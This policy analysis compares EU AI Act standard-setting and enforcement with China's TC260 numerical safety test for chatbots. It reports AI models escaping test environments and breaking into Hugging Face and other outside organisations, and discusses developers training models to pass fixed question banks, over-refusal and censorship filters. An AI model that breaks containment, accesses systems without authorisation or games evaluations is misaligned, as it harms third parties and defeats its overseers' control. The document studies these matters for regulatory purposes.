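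| January 2026 | Public enquiry closes on a draft about quality management |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish that standard, and the postponement takes effect |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal |
| March 2027 | Listed publication date for the risk management standard |
| May 2027 | Listed publication date for part of the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight |
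| December 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products |

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up. In September 2025 their technical board stopped registering AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had gone through public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But a later issue (2026) reported that the quality management draft had not received the required level of approval.

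CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished version in July. Providers could use it to gain the presumption of conformity from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the request. This first standard covers one of the Act's most procedural duties, the Article 17 requirement to run a quality management system. A provider can now gain a presumption that its procedures comply, but not yet that its product is accurate enough.

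The delay looks more understandable when compared with the time other standards take. The EU takes an average of six years to set a standard, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The original timetable for AI allowed about a third of the average time, on a subject with few settled methods. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are late.

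The new timetable has a little slack. If the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with the first one, providers will have the presumption of conformity by about June, six months before their duties start. However, some of the draft's requirements rely on the document about logging and human oversight, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists for 30 May, two months later. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German standards body was still taking comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026.

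### The digital omnibus

Legislators postponed the duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute". The regulation delayed the start date for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

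The regulation gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay, and the European Parliament's briefing also mentions trouble setting up national authorities. Without the standards, a small company selling hiring software would have had to pay lawyers to guess what level of risk was acceptable, and some countries might not have had a regulator ready to answer its questions.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date leaves those demands largely unchanged. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

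A delay also leaves the people the duties should protect with less protection. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant in 2027, its provider may not have had to do any of the work Article 9 describes, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that slower competitors saved, which may affect how early both groups prepare for December 2027. But the National Law Review warns companies not to treat the omnibus as a broad pause, because other parts of the Act already apply.

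### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Unlike companies, charities and universities often cannot afford to send staff to years of meetings.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that the standards bodies did not have to identify the people writing the standards and did not publish the minutes of their meetings, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*. The Ombudsman reports that when someone asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, its staff replied that they held no documents showing them. In an earlier reply, the European Commission (2025) wrote that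 it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, and could only decide whether to endorse a finished standard.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures.

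Access to the text is another problem. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40, which is trivial for a software company but may put off a volunteer group that wants to comment. According to Euronews (2024), the EU's highest court ruled that year that the public interest justified giving two non-profit groups the harmonised standards they had requested. But access to finished standards doesn't help anyone influence a draft.

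The 55% figure shows who sits on the committees, but not what they changed. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and some committee members represent other interests. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning and says its processes can be verified, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The missing risk level doesn't prove industry influence either, since NIST also left it out, for its own reasons. To show influence, outsiders would have to compare successive drafts with the comments of named members, which they can't do while the minutes and affiliations stay private.

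### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice that it published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, civil society groups and others. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and the European Parliament's briefing stresses that following the code, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not bring a presumption of conformity.

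The companies that signed the code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The safety chapter's measure on reporting deadlines is one of its most specific. A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a serious incident must send the AI Office a first report within:

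- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

An inspector could check compliance by comparing the date when the company learned of the incident with the date of its report. The code may also cover incidents that the Act leaves out. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the draft risk management standard adapts, covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A developer could argue that an AI agent's break-in at a software company fits none of these if it did little damage, but that argument would be harder to make for a developer that had signed the code.

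The code is much less specific about when a developer must withhold a model. Signatories agree to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable, but each company defines acceptable risk, as OpenAI does in its legal framework.

There is little systematic evidence of what signatories changed, but two incidents at OpenAI provide some evidence about the reporting duty. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. When its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI notified the EU, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

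A precise deadline therefore did not guarantee a report. OpenAI may not have considered the May incident serious enough to need one. It also had little to lose, because the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

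### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, have models restricted or recalled, and fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent more than 30 developers questions on topics including security, independent testing and how they monitor models in use.

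The AI Office then turned to two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face breach, and a test in which an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's wider security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

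People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the argument, which rests on three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is whoever places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. If OpenAI was testing a model it had never released, the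 model was outside the definition and OpenAI was not yet its provider, so the duties to assess risks and report incidents had not begun.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. That reading fits a duty to reduce risk, since a developer can do little about a model's training once the model is on sale. It is most convincing for a model that the developer later releases, and the hardest case is one that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

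Andrš argues that even unreleased models may fall under the Act. Recital 97, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, gives this some support. It excludes a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that the Act covers some internal uses. The Commission might argue that a model loose in another company's systems no longer serves a purely internal process. It could also bring a case about the released models that took part, or treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which Bloomberg's sources think possible.

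Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, centred on the point when a product reaches the market. An exemption for research fits that design and spares universities a lot of paperwork, but it is based on the assumption that experiments stay in the laboratory.

As with New York's hiring law, this dispute is about which activities the rules cover, so a harmonised standard on containing models would not settle it. The AI Office's strongest sanction, restricting a model, may not help either. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that the developer could say it had shut that model down and was using another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify what they can require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. This would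 be a specific instruction to mitigate harm, and an inspector could verify it.

### Whether the duties had to wait

Developers of general-purpose AI models received general duties in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, and the Commission could enforce those duties a year later. Providers of high-risk systems received no enforceable duties, and the only standard they received was on quality management. Legislators could therefore have started the high-risk duties on time despite the missing standards, and limited fines to obvious neglect, such as never testing hiring software, until the details were ready.

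There is a reasonable case for treating large developers differently from the smaller firms that sell or build high-risk systems. The AI Office can question each of the few large developers, while Kaplow's reasoning favours detailed rules for the many smaller firms. But the smaller firms have waited longest for such rules, and under the risk management draft each would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

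The arrangement for frontier developers is closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, and it too depends on a regulator that can judge the answers it receives. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Office is also still deciding who should do some of the checking, and has published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

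## China's numerical standard for generative AI

China has set pass marks for chatbots offered to the public, whereas the European draft leaves each company to decide how much risk is too much. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, specifies how many questions to put to the model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. It was issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the numbers.

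| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of any size | No more than 5% unlawful or harmful content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% clean |
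| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Unlike NIST, TC260 chose one risk tolerance for everybody. Neither version of the standard explains why the figure for answers is 90% rather than 80% or 99%.

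### Taking the test

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services (such as medical information).

A developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the first 17 risks and 20 or more for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It also writes rules for recognising each risk in an answer. The assessment then goes roughly like this:

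1. Staff draw 1,000 questions at random and read the model's answers. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks, and at least 900 must pass.
2. Software checks the answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, with the same pass mark. The 2024 version requires one run with keywords and another with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.
3. Staff draw 300 questions from a second bank, on subversion, discrimination and the rest of the first 17 risks. The model must refuse at least 285.
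4. They draw 300 from a third bank, of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, its history, and health. The model may refuse no more than 15.
5. The company reports whether it meets each provision. If it did the assessment itself, three responsible people sign, including its legal representative.

The fourth step is there because a model that refused every question would pass the first three.

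All this is easy to audit, but the developer writes the test questions, the scoring criteria and the report. The 2025 version suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The assessment method does not require questions the model has never seen, so a developer could train the model to pass the test without making it safer on other questions.

The requirements are also less rigid than they look in the table. Under the 2024 version, a company can use a different safeguard if it proves that the effect is the same, and a company that misses some requirements can report that it meets them "partially" and describe its plan for the rest. The 2025 version keeps the 90% pass rate among its requirements but moves the refusal rates, sample sizes and question banks to an appendix marked "for reference".

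### Why developers follow it

The prefix GB/T marks a national standard as voluntary. Developers follow this one because of the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. TC260 tells providers to use its assessment when they file and to submit the report. A company could propose its own test but would have to persuade the regulator that it was as good.

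Companies filed 238 services in 2024, according to Pan and Xu, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice also reports another 955 applications that run on somebody else's filed model and need only a local registration. Applications already on the market must display the model's name and filing number, so compliance is much easier to check than under New York's hiring law. But the notice doesn't give the number of rejected filings or any test scores.

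The regulator tests models itself as well as relying on the company's report. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, according to the passage in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said that a special team from the CAC had visited and that passing took several months (Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*). Euronews reported that another company failed its first round without understanding why, and passed after "guessing and adjusting".

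The pass mark was published, but that company still didn't know what the regulator wanted. The standard specifies how many answers must be acceptable, but whether a given answer "harms the national image" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable care". An official and a developer could apply the 90% threshold to the same thousand answers and disagree about whether the model passed.

Enforcement continues after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action over more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a July digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. After a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its filters for political and pornographic content. Both are changes to products, not just paperwork, though the CAC is the source for both.

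### Did the numbers matter, or the filing?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four models from China refused far more often than the five from elsewhere:

| Model | When tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

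The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain all of it. Training data probably explains some of the gap, since all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than a model's country of origin.

The dates help to separate the two causes. The researchers tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot came after the Measures but before TC260 published its final numbers in February 2024. Their developers were subject to a broadly worded ban on subversive and separatist content and a compulsory assessment, and the models already refused often. DeepSeek, tested after the numbers were published, refused more often than one of these models and less often than the other. On this evidence, a general prohibition was enough to produce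 refusals once companies needed approval to launch.

This evidence is weak. Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot establish causation. Four models are also a very small sample, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate. TC260 had circulated a draft in October 2023, so some developers may have seen the numbers early. A better test would compare successive models that one company released before and after February 2024.

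The numbers probably had more influence on how companies did the work. An engineer couldn't infer from a general ban on harmful content that they should sample 4,000 items of training data or update a list of 10,000 keywords every week. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals may also have discouraged companies from making their models refuse too much. Without it, a developer facing an absolute ban and a powerful regulator would be safest if its model refused anything remotely political. Nobody seems to have measured whether wrongful refusals fell after 2024.

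### Hosted services and downloadable weights

People can use many Chinese models through the company's website or download the weights and run the model themselves. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five websites in March 2025 with 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and inspected the traffic between the server and the browser. The study found filters outside the model that blocked some questions on arrival, some after a web search, and some while the answer was appearing. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts exclude refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao may be less permissive than it looks.

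The filters can be crude. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced the answer with a content warning. The filters were also inconsistent. Of 349 questions that a service blocked at least once at the answer stage, it blocked only 29 in all five attempts.

People who download the weights avoid these filters, but not every restriction. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 model still refused political questions when they ran it on their own machines. The wording of the standard may be part of the reason. TC260 defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a developer cannot reach the 90% by adding a filter to its website. It has to change the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that change, even in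 countries where the standard doesn't apply.

Censorship in a Chinese model doesn't always carry over to a model trained on its output. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Researchers trained a second model on the first one's output, and the second model said the evidence showed that the camps existed.

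### Written in under five months

TC260 finished its document less than five months after releasing the October 2023 draft. The EU's first AI standard took 41 months and sets no pass mark for products. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because TC260 did not need agreement from the standards bodies of many countries, and China's full national standard took until April 2025. Still, TC260's document is evidence against the claim that nobody can write detailed requirements for a technology that changes this fast.

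TC260 also partly addressed the problem of outdated rules by fixing the number of questions and the pass mark, while developers are supposed to update the questions monthly. The core figures are the same in both versions of the standard, although the models changed greatly in between. Kaplow's reasoning about cost also applies, since companies have used the same test for more than a thousand services.

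Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped write both versions of the standard, and DeepSeek joined for the second. Their involvement may explain why developers found the tests feasible, and perhaps why the pass marks allow some errors. Beijing was also loosening restrictions to boost growth from 2022 to early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

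### What the questions leave out

A chatbot could give a method of self-harm every time a user asks for one and still pass the 1,000-question test. The closest of the 31 risks is "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", which needs only 20 questions. That is 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the chatbot failed all ten and answered everything else well, it would score 99%, and it could fail another 90 and still pass. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because its question bank has to cover only the first 17 risks, and this is not one of them. The invented rule that a chatbot must pass 495 of 500 self-harm questions would stop the release.

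The standard applies a single pass mark to the average score across 31 risks, so a model can do well on common subjects and pass despite failing completely on a rare one. The minimum numbers of questions give most weight to political content and discrimination. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this without making the standard less precise.

Counting refusals also has a drawback, because a model can withhold an answer without refusing. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A count of refusals would record that as an answer. The standard calls for accuracy but sets no numerical target for it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese ones more often deflected a question when the conversation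 was in Chinese. They also refused more requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request.

The standard has little on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. For example, a developer preparing for filing has a quota of 50 questions on regional discrimination but none on biological weapons. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and that people might use it to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks. The 2025 version drops the passage, though it adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The officials responsible may intend to address the larger dangers in other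 documents, as they have with services that imitate human company, which received separate rules in July 2026.

US government tests show what such a gap can look like. In July 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that had drafted the misuse guidance, examined a model from Z.ai, which had helped write the 2024 standard under its earlier name, Zhipu. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it worked through ten tasks that involved building attacks on a web browser's software without ever refusing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

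CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so Z.ai's own website may block more requests. Security researchers also build such attacks for legitimate reasons, so a refusal would not always be right. A test made up only of openly harmful requests would have shown just the first result. To detect the second, TC260 would need to add tasks in which the model acts over many steps and nobody states a harmful purpose, and then decide which of those tasks a model should decline.
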